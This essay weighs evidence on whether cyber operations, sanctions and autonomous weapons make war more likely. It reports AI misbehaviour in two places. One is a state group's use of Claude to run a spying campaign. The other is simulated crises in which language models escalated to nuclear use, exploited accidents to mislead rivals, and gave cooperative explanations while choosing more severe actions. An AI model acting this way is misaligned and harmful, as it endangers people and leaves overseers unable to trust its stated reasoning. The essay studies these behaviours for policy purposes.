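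Officials might react differently from the public. *The cyber spiral* found in experiments that practitioners, like the public, considered cyber activity less escalatory than physical force. But officials in wargames have behaved as if it were more dangerous. The Naval War College ran six crisis games between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 American officials and experts. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after using conventional weapons. Some feared that hacking could "lead to nuclear war".

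If players hold back because they think cyberattacks are dangerous, a real cyberattack in a crisis may alarm the other side instead of offering a way to de-escalate. Americans also played most of the roles in the games, so the results are weak evidence of how leaders in Beijing or Moscow would react.

### Cyber attacks during a war

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of cyber attacks and physical violence in eastern Ukraine and found that the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to battlefield events, and data from Syria gave a similar result. The study tests whether hacking changes the course of a war, so it cannot show whether hacking would start one.

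Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 was a harder test, because Russia had more to gain by disabling Ukraine's networks at once. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) lists ways cyberattacks might help an army, such as knocking out radar so its forces could approach unseen. The Carnegie Endowment judges that Russian cyberattacks may have helped the invasion modestly at the start, perhaps by disabling satellite modems, and have done negligible damage since.

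Cyber operations win a concession about one time in 36. This low rate helps explain why hacking has not led to war, but it also limits what a coexistence treaty could gain by permitting hacking. If A wants B's province, hacking is a poor substitute for an army. Valeriano and Jensen add that every concession in their data also followed other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

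The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on commercial theft is the best test so far of a negotiated limit on hacking. It barred each government from committing such theft or "knowingly" supporting it. The two leaders also agreed to answer requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and to set up two high-level working groups and a hotline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* suggests that an American threat of sanctions helped persuade China to negotiate.

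The agreement provided no inspectors, so much of the public evidence came from security companies. Porter (2017), in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*, describes a study by his employer, FireEye, of 182 break-ins at American targets by 72 Chinese groups since early 2013. Break-ins had been falling before the agreement, and after it, theft of intellectual property dropped to almost nothing.

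FireEye could have missed thefts from companies that did not hire security firms, or from their partners abroad. But its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, and Porter doubts that theft on the old scale could have continued unnoticed. Chinese hackers kept stealing defence and dual-use technology, which the agreement allowed. They also collected business intelligence, probably to help Chinese firms in negotiations, which came closer to violating the agreement.

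The decline began before the agreement, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army that employed many of the hackers. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* also considers the possibility that hackers had only become harder to detect. But the agreement at least gave China a reason not to resume the hacking it had been cutting back.

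In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the deal (The Washington Times, 2018). The two countries were by then in a trade war, and the United States had already imposed tariffs partly over technology theft, so China had less to lose by stealing again. The agreement had no penalty for a breach and no arbitrator to decide whether one had occurred. Still, three years of partial restraint was more than most sceptics expected in 2015.

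### Malware in power and water systems

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has kept access to power and water systems across the United States so it could shut them down later. The Washington Times (2026) reports that American agencies detected Chinese hackers mainly in communications, energy, transport and water networks, including on Guam, an American island whose military bases would matter in a war over Taiwan.

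Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. The United States has done something similar. In June 2019 it revealed that it had put malware in Russia's power grid as a warning. None of this has caused a war, but the malware has mostly gone unused.

A hidden weapon of this kind can make a crisis harder to settle. Suppose malware in B's power grid would raise A's chance of winning the disputed province from 0.6 to 0.7. War is then worth 60 to A. B does not know about the malware, thinks war is worth 50 to A, and offers 55. A could ask for more, but if it revealed the malware to prove its strength, B would remove the malware. A may therefore attack, even though B would have offered 60 if it had known A's real chance of winning.

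Time pressure makes this worse. Healey and Jervis (2020) accept that cyber operations can ease tension between rivals while war seems unlikely. But they also describe an "escalation inversion" near the brink of war, when the same capabilities encourage an early attack because they work best as a surprise. B could also find the malware during a crisis and conclude that an attack was about to begin. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that existing findings may not apply to a crisis between great powers, because no such crisis had occurred for two decades.

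Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, supports a ban on entering civilian utilities for any purpose. A treaty with such a ban would also oblige the United States to stay out of Russian and Chinese utilities, and compliance would be hard to verify. Robert Lee, whose company Dragos investigates break-ins at utilities, told The Record that there are compromised sites "we will never find" (*Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still active critical infrastructure*).

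Hackers have recently started to use such access. Segal and Ferren (2026) write in *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* that in July 2026 at least twelve American states reported attacks on water utilities by Iran-backed hackers, some of which caused a loss of water pressure. Iranian hackers also reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in August. The United States had already gone to war with Iran that year, so these attacks don't show whether the same acts would start a war between countries at peace.

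### Nuclear command systems

An intruder in a nuclear command network might only want warning of a launch. But the victim could not be sure, and Porter points out that software for spying on a headquarters might also block its orders or issue false ones. A government that discovered such an intrusion might let field commanders launch on their own authority, or plan to fire earlier. Either would increase the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

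States have already attacked systems close to this limit. Under Obama, the United States used cyber operations against the command and guidance systems of North Korean missile tests. North Korea kept developing its missiles and did not go to war in response, but blocking a test is much less threatening than blocking a state's ability to retaliate.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) reports a wargame with 580 players in which some teams had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command, some had a weakness in their own, and some had both or neither. Players who knew about a weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger was overconfidence among players with the cyber weapon, who were more willing to attack the other side's nuclear forces. Weaknesses also led some players to delegate or automate the decision to launch.

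The earlier deterrence example shows how overconfidence could be disastrous. Suppose A would gain 50 by attacking B, but would lose cities worth 1,000 if B retaliated. A thinks its malware will block retaliation 99 times in 100, so it expects an average loss of 10 from retaliation and attacks for an apparent net gain of 40. If the malware really works only 90 times in 100, the expected loss from retaliation is 100, and the attack leaves A worse off by 50 on average. A cannot safely test the malware on B's real system, because B might notice.

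### Attacks run by AI

Nearly all this evidence comes from operations that people planned and carried out. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, with people intervening at only a few points. In August 2026 the US government warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against the controllers that run industrial equipment.

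Findings about what governments want may still apply to AI-run operations, because a government that does not want a war can tell an AI system to stop where its human hackers would have stopped. Findings that depend on how many operations there are, and how well people control them, are less secure. If each operation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crisis, the 21 or so known incidents a year in the dataset would carry an annual risk of about 2 per cent. With 2,000 operations a year, the risk would be about 86 per cent, even if each was as carefully limited as before.

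Cyberattacks have long been minor, but they might also become more serious as attackers become more capable. *The Cyber Gap* reports that AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The same tools can help defenders strengthen the software. The United States leads China in AI by only some months. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from these tools.

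Software that spreads by itself is harder to limit. In *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Fei (2026) worries about AI-enabled worms that change their methods as they move through a network. NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine in 2017, could not do this, yet it reached more than 60 countries, including Russia, and did over $10 billion of damage. No country went to war over it, which is encouraging, but the damage was mostly financial.

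AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Porter explains that investigators recognise hacking groups partly because they reuse tools, infrastructure and people. An AI system that wrote new tools for every target would leave fewer of these patterns. If the survey results are right, the public in the attacked country would then be less willing to retaliate. This might lead to fewer mistaken wars but more attacks.

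The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the problem. Stan (2026), in *What the US-China AI talks are really about*, relayed a report that Washington would raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the September 2026 summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety. Such a channel could help either side explain that a worm had escaped by accident, but it would be less useful if an attack did its damage before officials could talk, or if the other side did not believe them.

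### Do sanctions replace war or provoke it?

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson promised that an economic boycott would be a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that made force unnecessary. The historian Nicholas Mulder writes in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the founders of the League of Nations had seen the Allied blockade weaken Germany in the First World War and thought the threat of another would deter aggressors. The threat of sanctions worked at first against small states, helping persuade Yugoslavia to withdraw its troops from Albania in 1921 and Greece to stop its invasion of Bulgaria in 1925.

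League of Nations sanctions failed against larger states. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, most League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, and Italy won the war the next year. Mulder argues that the sanctions also gave Germany and Japan another reason for war by making them fear a blockade. Both tried to become self-sufficient, and conquering territory with food, oil and metals was one way to do it.

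This argument explains the timing of German policy better than its aims. Hitler had written about conquering land in the east ten years before the League imposed sanctions on Italy. Still, fear of a blockade made conquest look more urgent and perhaps more defensible to officials who did not share all his beliefs.

Japan in 1941 is the standard example of sanctions provoking war. Japan imported about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. American officials then refused to release money for oil, which turned the freeze into a complete embargo, possibly more than Roosevelt had intended. Japan had enough oil in stock for roughly two years. Its leaders could withdraw from their conquests, wait until the navy ran out of fuel, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. In December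 they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering with that seizure.

An embargo of this kind can create a commitment problem even if the state imposing it grows no stronger. As B runs out of fuel, its chance of winning a war falls, so it may prefer to fight while it still can. But the embargo did not cause Japan's war in China, which had begun in 1937, and more American oil would have helped Japan continue it.

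Generalising from such cases in *Economic Interdependence and War*, Dale Copeland (2015) argues that a state that depends on trade stays peaceful while it expects the trade to continue, and becomes dangerous when it expects to lose it. Suppose trade is worth 30 to B and being cut off is worth −40. If B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 23. At 50 per cent, peace is worth −5, so B would prefer even a war worth 0.

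A trading partner might attack before anyone has imposed an embargo because its leaders expect to lose trade. This explanation is difficult to test because historians have to reconstruct what leaders expected and already know which of them went to war. Leaders who want a war for other reasons may also use complaints about trade to justify it.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, finds that sanctions were at least partly successful in 34 per cent of cases since the First World War. The rate was 51 per cent when the aim was a modest change of policy and 21 per cent when it was to stop a military adventure. The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had counted among 115 cases, and accepted just five. He thought force had decided 18 of the others.

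Pape's standard is strict, since sanctions can help even when force plays a part. Counts of imposed sanctions also leave out many successful threats, because a target that gives in to a threat never faces the sanctions. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi (2014) therefore included threats in a dataset of 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005.

It is similarly hard to tell from statistics whether sanctions provoke military clashes, because states usually impose sanctions on countries they are already quarrelling with. David Lektzian and Christopher Sprecher (2007) found that clashes became more likely after one state imposed sanctions on another, but the quarrel could cause both the sanctions and the clashes.

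Both claims about sanctions can be true in different circumstances. A government under pressure to make a modest concession can lose less by conceding than by fighting. Pressure is more dangerous when it cuts off something vital, the target can fight before its supplies run out, and ending the pressure would require a concession its rulers would rather fight than make. Japan met all three conditions in 1941. Russia, which exports oil and food, did not face the same deadline after 2022.

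### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China have been testing these limits since 2022, when Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and military equipment. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China then restricted some rare earths in April 2025, added wider controls in October, and suspended those in November after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

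The dispute continued after the truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China added ten American firms to its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls through data centres abroad, and China promised to respond. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

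China then held back. On 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, though it could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. A Chinese airline also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The scholar Zhao Minghao said that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington went further.

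China and the United States can each hurt the other, which probably helps to restrain both. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped persuade Washington to back down in 2025. The new rule threatens two of China's sources of advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of that power from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

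An embargo on chips should make war less tempting than an embargo on oil, because a navy burns its oil while chips keep working after the embargo begins. China therefore does not face a date on which its computers stop. It also could not be confident of capturing Taiwan's chip factories intact. A chip embargo would be more dangerous during a race for AI in which the side with fewer chips falls further behind each month.

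Copeland's theory suggests watching what the two governments expect from trade. China's pause on wider rare-earth controls now lasts only until 10 January 2027, and an American investigation could bring new tariffs before then. Short truces avoid the worst measures but give companies little reason to rely on foreign supplies. As both countries build their own mines and chip factories, each will lose less if trade stops, so each will have less fear of being cut off but also less reason for restraint.

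### Which limits would probably hold

A treaty could tolerate espionage and minor disruption with some confidence that they would not lead to war. Rival governments have practised both for more than twenty years and usually answer in kind or not at all, and the gains from each incident are too small to justify a war. AI could change this by increasing the number of operations, so the treaty should require each state to keep people responsible for its campaigns and maintain a channel for reporting accidents.

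A ban on commercial theft could hold for a few years if companies can measure compliance and the thief still has something to lose. The 2015 agreement suggests that such a ban will not survive a wider breakdown in relations. Restrictions on particular goods seem compatible with peace when the target has other suppliers or can end the restrictions through concessions it is willing to make. Completely cutting off something vital should be subject to stricter conditions, such as agreed terms for lifting the cut-off and a minimum supply for civilians.

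Nobody has tested whether nuclear powers would leave malware unused in each other's power grids during a serious crisis, or how one would react to finding an intruder in its nuclear command system. Surveys cannot settle either question, and a real test could be catastrophic. A government that found malware in either system during a crisis would also have very little time to decide what it was for. A treaty should therefore forbid states from accessing each other's grids and nuclear command systems in peacetime, even though some violations would go undetected.

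## Do automated weapons make war more likely?

Automated weapons at a border could leave people even less time to think than malware in a power grid does. They could also make war more likely by reducing the political consequences of launching an attack, or by making an attack easier to win. A ban on invasion would have to deal with each of these dangers differently, and the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

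### Fewer soldiers at risk

A leader who attacks with machines has to answer for fewer deaths among their own soldiers. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force because they seem low-risk to the states that use them.

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) tested whether the American public thinks this way. Each respondent read one version of a mock news story, in which the United States planned to attack al Qaeda training camps in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. One sample of 1,000 adults was representative of the US population, and a second sample of 1,202 came from an online labour market.

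In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest possible support were 28 per cent lower among respondents who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones. If half of the drone group had given the strongest support, for example, about 42 per cent of the paratrooper group would have. The gap was slightly larger in the online sample. Respondents expected more American casualties from a ground attack but did not expect it to be less successful or to kill more civilians. This suggests that the risk to soldiers explains much of the difference.

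Survey respondents supported using drones and crewed aircraft about equally. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because enemies have shot down so few American pilots in recent decades that all air attacks now seem safe. If so, much of what makes war politically easier predates drones and depends on having an enemy that cannot shoot back.

Even the modest gap in public support between using drones and using ground troops may not be real. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, note that people may treat the choice of weapon as a clue about the conflict, since a government might choose drones when the ground is especially dangerous. To remove that clue, they ran three new experiments in which they told respondents that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used. Support for the attack was the same for both.

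All these experiments surveyed Americans about military action against militants. None tested whether citizens of any country would support taking a neighbour's province, which would last longer and put people at risk during the occupation. Initial support can also fade. Nor do recent wars suggest that leaders are waiting for robots before they use force. The United States sent soldiers in helicopters to capture Nicolás Maduro. Azerbaijan relied heavily on drones in its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and still lost about 2,900 soldiers in six weeks.

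Russia is the best reason to keep worrying that automated weapons make war more likely. Its government has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, but it has also tried to hide their political effect. After it called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of men left the country, and it has since recruited mainly by paying volunteers large sums. Even a ruler who faces no real election would therefore gain something from replacing soldiers with machines.

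### When the aircraft that falls has no crew

States may also find a clash easier to forgive when they lose machines rather than people. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), national security professionals decided how to respond after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. Some were told that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, but the scenarios were otherwise identical. Those who lost a drone retaliated less severely.

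Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist who designed wargames involving drones, argues in *Game of Drones* that replacing crewed aircraft with drones makes clashes more frequent but less intense, because states take more risks with a drone and feel less pressure to retaliate if it is lost. He does not conclude that drones make the world safer overall.

Some real incidents fit this pattern. According to The World (2022), the crisis that followed Iran's shooting down of an American aircraft in 2019 did not become a war because the aircraft was a drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force. But governments chose which incidents to risk, so these cases are weaker evidence than the games, in which chance decided who lost a drone.

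The restraint that states show after losing a drone does not extend to drone attacks against them. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

Whether drones raise the total risk of war depends on how many more clashes they cause and how much less dangerous each clash becomes. Suppose two rivals have ten clashes a decade, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war in that decade is about 18 per cent. If drones triple the number of clashes and halve the danger of each, the chance rises to 26 per cent. If they triple the number but cut the danger of each to a quarter, it falls to 14 per cent. No wargame has measured both numbers, so the net effect is unknown.

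### How two automated systems could start a fight

People need time to exercise restraint. Suppose jamming sends one of state A's patrol robots 200 metres across the border into state B, where a sentry gun destroys it. A's radar traces the shots, and A's artillery fires at the gun. B's system detects the shells and immediately launches B's rockets, which might be destroyed if it waited. Each system follows a rule that its owner considered defensive, and the whole exchange could take a minute.

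The rules for replying to an attack matter as much as the speed of the replies. Suppose each reply takes 20 seconds and officers need three minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, which leaves time for nine replies. If each reply is 50 per cent larger than the attack it answers, the ninth is 38 times as large as the first attack. If each system may use only 80 per cent of the force it has just received, the ninth reply is at most about 13 per cent of the first attack, and the fighting dies out even if no one intervenes.

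Financial markets have had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No comparable body can pause the weapons of two hostile armies at once, so each army would have to build a pause into its own systems and trust the other to keep it there.

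Automated weapons have already made fatal mistakes. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot batteries mistook a British jet and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Nobody fired back because the aircraft were friendly, but the same mistake against a rival's aircraft in a crisis could start the sequence described above.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia, in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to show how determined they were. This is worrying because the signal works only by making an accident harder to stop. But this was a single exploratory game, so it shows that people can make this mistake, not how often they would. Wong and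 colleagues recommend testing more scenarios.

### Language models in simulated crises

Border guns and missile defences run on narrower software than a language model. A language model is more likely to advise a commander or draft a list of options, so tests of language models are mainly evidence about these slower decisions.

According to Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries. Another model described the consequences of their decisions in scenarios that included an invasion and a cyberattack. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but all five models escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now several generations old.

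Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
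|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

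About 86 per cent of the games included such an accident, and only the side that had it knew it was accidental. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its rival now overestimated its recklessness, and decided to use that impression to keep the territory it had gained.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Threats usually failed, with one side backing down only a quarter of the time after the other took a nuclear step. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a minimal one.

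These results are alarming, but the game encouraged aggression. Territory determined the winner, and some scenarios included a warning to the rising power that it might not get another opportunity. Losing a city did no harm to the model itself. Payne also notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, in several versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, though models chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Each question stood alone, with no opponent and no losing position to escape, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's games. This suggests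 that a model can pass a written test and still behave badly in a long crisis.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A commander who consulted such a model only once could not tell whether it would give the opposite advice if asked again.

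The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since the two countries have different nuclear policies. But a state that expected its rival's model to be aggressive could become more aggressive itself.

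*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which neither of the other studies did, using crisis exercises that American universities had run with their students. In the first round, six models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. The models' actions became more severe in the second round, while their explanations still emphasised stability and cooperation, so an official who read only the explanations could miss the change. However, the students escalated too, and their choices are poor evidence of how a cabinet would act.

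The simplest experiment, in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), is the most informative about treaties. Models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. Each did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful while the other attacked, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. The results below are from 80 games in each version.

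| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two models, unknown length | 65% |
| Same, but with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three models, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two models, told that there were ten rounds | 100% |

The messages were not binding, but they still prevented about a third of the wars. Knowing which round was the last made war more likely, because a model then has no future cooperation to protect. If both sides expect an attack in the last round, they have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. Chupilkin is right to warn against applying the percentages to states, because a real attack destroys things, whereas the models were given only a ranking of outcomes.

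Simulated crises represent real command poorly. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, and a real leader can delay, call an ally or ask for better intelligence. But officials under pressure may accept the first option a machine gives them. The simulations are better evidence that a machine's advice would be unreliable than that it would lead to war.

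Fujimoto and Benz go further and argue that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced between states that let such models make military decisions, because nobody can verify how a model would decide. That seems too strong, since states have counted each other's missiles even though nobody can verify how a president would decide. The argument is a good reason to limit what the machines can do instead of relying on a promise about how they will decide.

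### What Ukraine shows about attack and defence

If drones make attacks fail, they should discourage invasion, however cheap attacks become. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, and it mostly suggests that drones help the defender at the front, because they can hit tanks and trucks gathering for an attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, Russia captured about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, or 0.7 per cent of Ukraine. By Ukraine's count, more than 420,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year, about a hundred for each square kilometre captured.

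Drones are only part of the reason advances in Ukraine have been slow. Minefields and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's armoured offensive in the summer of 2023, when small attack drones were less common than they later became. Shortages of shells and trained soldiers have also slowed both armies.

Armour can still break through where the defence is thin. In August 2024 Ukrainian units jammed Russian drones, crossed into Russia's Kursk region and, by Ukraine's account, took about 1,000 square kilometres in a week. Russian drone teams then attacked the Ukrainians' main supply road. These attacks and North Korean troops helped Russia retake almost all of the territory by the middle of March 2025.

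The same method works for an invader. If A's drones can destroy every truck that supplies B's trenches, B's soldiers eventually have to leave, and A's infantry can walk in. In 2020, Azerbaijan's drones similarly destroyed Armenian tanks, guns and air defences that had little protection against them. Drones seem to help whichever side has more of them and can keep its own supplies moving. This is usually easier for the defender because it is closer to home and can stay hidden, but it does not always succeed.

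A stable front also does little to protect civilians behind it. By Ukraine's count, Russia launched more than 50,000 long-range drones at the country in 2025. UN monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in January of that year than any other weapon. Drone operators near Kherson have hunted individual people in streets and gardens. Such attacks let an army that cannot advance keep hurting its enemy, though they have not captured cities.

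Defending cities also used to cost much more than attacking them. A long-range drone costs roughly $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Stopping 500 drones with one Patriot missile each would cost $2 billion, against $17.5 million for the drones. Small interceptor drones can make defense cheaper than attack. At $3,000 each, two for each attacking drone would cost $3 million, though they have to be in the right place and fast enough.

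The 2026 war against Iran shows what happens when the attacker controls the air. American forces averaged more than one strike a minute in the first 12 hours. Strong air defences have kept Russia and Ukraine from attacking each other on that scale with crewed aircraft. Iran could still launch missiles and cheap drones at Israel and the Gulf states. The war is therefore poor evidence about defence but fairly good evidence of the limits of deterrence, because each side could hurt the other from a distance and the bombing did not settle the nuclear dispute.

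### Would better autonomy help the invader?

Most attack drones still need a pilot and a link to that pilot, which limits how many an army can use at once. Autonomy would remove both requirements for attackers and defenders alike. An attacker could then concentrate a very large force in one place, while the defender would have to guard the whole border.

Suppose states A and B each have 10,000 autonomous drones, and B spreads its drones evenly along a 1,000-kilometre border, with 100 in every 10-kilometre sector. If A sends 5,000 into one sector, it outnumbers B there by 50 to one. But if B's drones can fly 50 kilometres sideways, B can bring in those from the five sectors on each side, giving it 1,100 and reducing A's advantage to about 4.5 to one. Longer range therefore helps the defender respond to a surprise attack, provided its warning system works and its drones survive the first strike.

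Robots that can hold ground would change more. If they could replace infantry, an attack might be just as slow but become acceptable because the losses would be machines instead of people. Today, ground robots mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers, and Ukraine's capture of a position with machines alone remains unusual. But suppose Russia had lost 420,000 robots at $20,000 each during its 2024 advance, instead of having 420,000 soldiers killed and wounded. The robots would have cost $8.4 billion, about 6 per cent of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of Russian military spending that year. The comparison is rough because one robot could not really do the work of one soldier and factories might not keep up with the losses.

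### What would matter to a state deciding whether to sign

When the prize is large, an attacker's chance of winning matters far more than the losses it avoids. In the disputed province example, robots that spared A all losses would raise the value of war to A from 50 to only 60, while defences that cut A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 would lower it to 30. B should therefore care more about the battlefield evidence than about opinion polls in A. Signing a ban is also less dangerous for B as long as the defender keeps its advantage, because B could probably survive if A broke it.

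When the prize is small, expected losses can determine whether a state attacks. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of seizing an islet worth 5, so the attempt is worth 3 before losses. A would not attack if it expected to lose 4, but it would if robots cut the expected loss to 1. A state with exposed islands or outposts therefore has more to fear from cheap machines than one with a single fortified border, and more reason to want penalties for small seizures.

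B would probably want a clause allowing it to destroy any armed machine that crosses the border. The wargames offer some evidence that B could do this with less risk of war, since losing a drone may provoke a milder response than losing a crew. The risk would fall further if both states capped automatic replies, kept them on their own side of the border and paused before answering a first shot. But A will accept a pause only if its weapons could survive an attack during it, so each side would have to protect its launchers well enough to wait.

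B might also avoid a treaty with a fixed end date. The games between language models are weak evidence about governments, but they illustrate an old problem in the theory of cooperation. A treaty that continues until a party gives notice would reduce this problem. The notice period should be long enough for B to rebuild its defences.

After signing, B would need to keep watching A's army, especially its ground robots. If A began building large numbers of robots that could search houses and guard a crossroads through the winter, B could no longer count on the prospect of heavy losses to deter A from occupying its territory.
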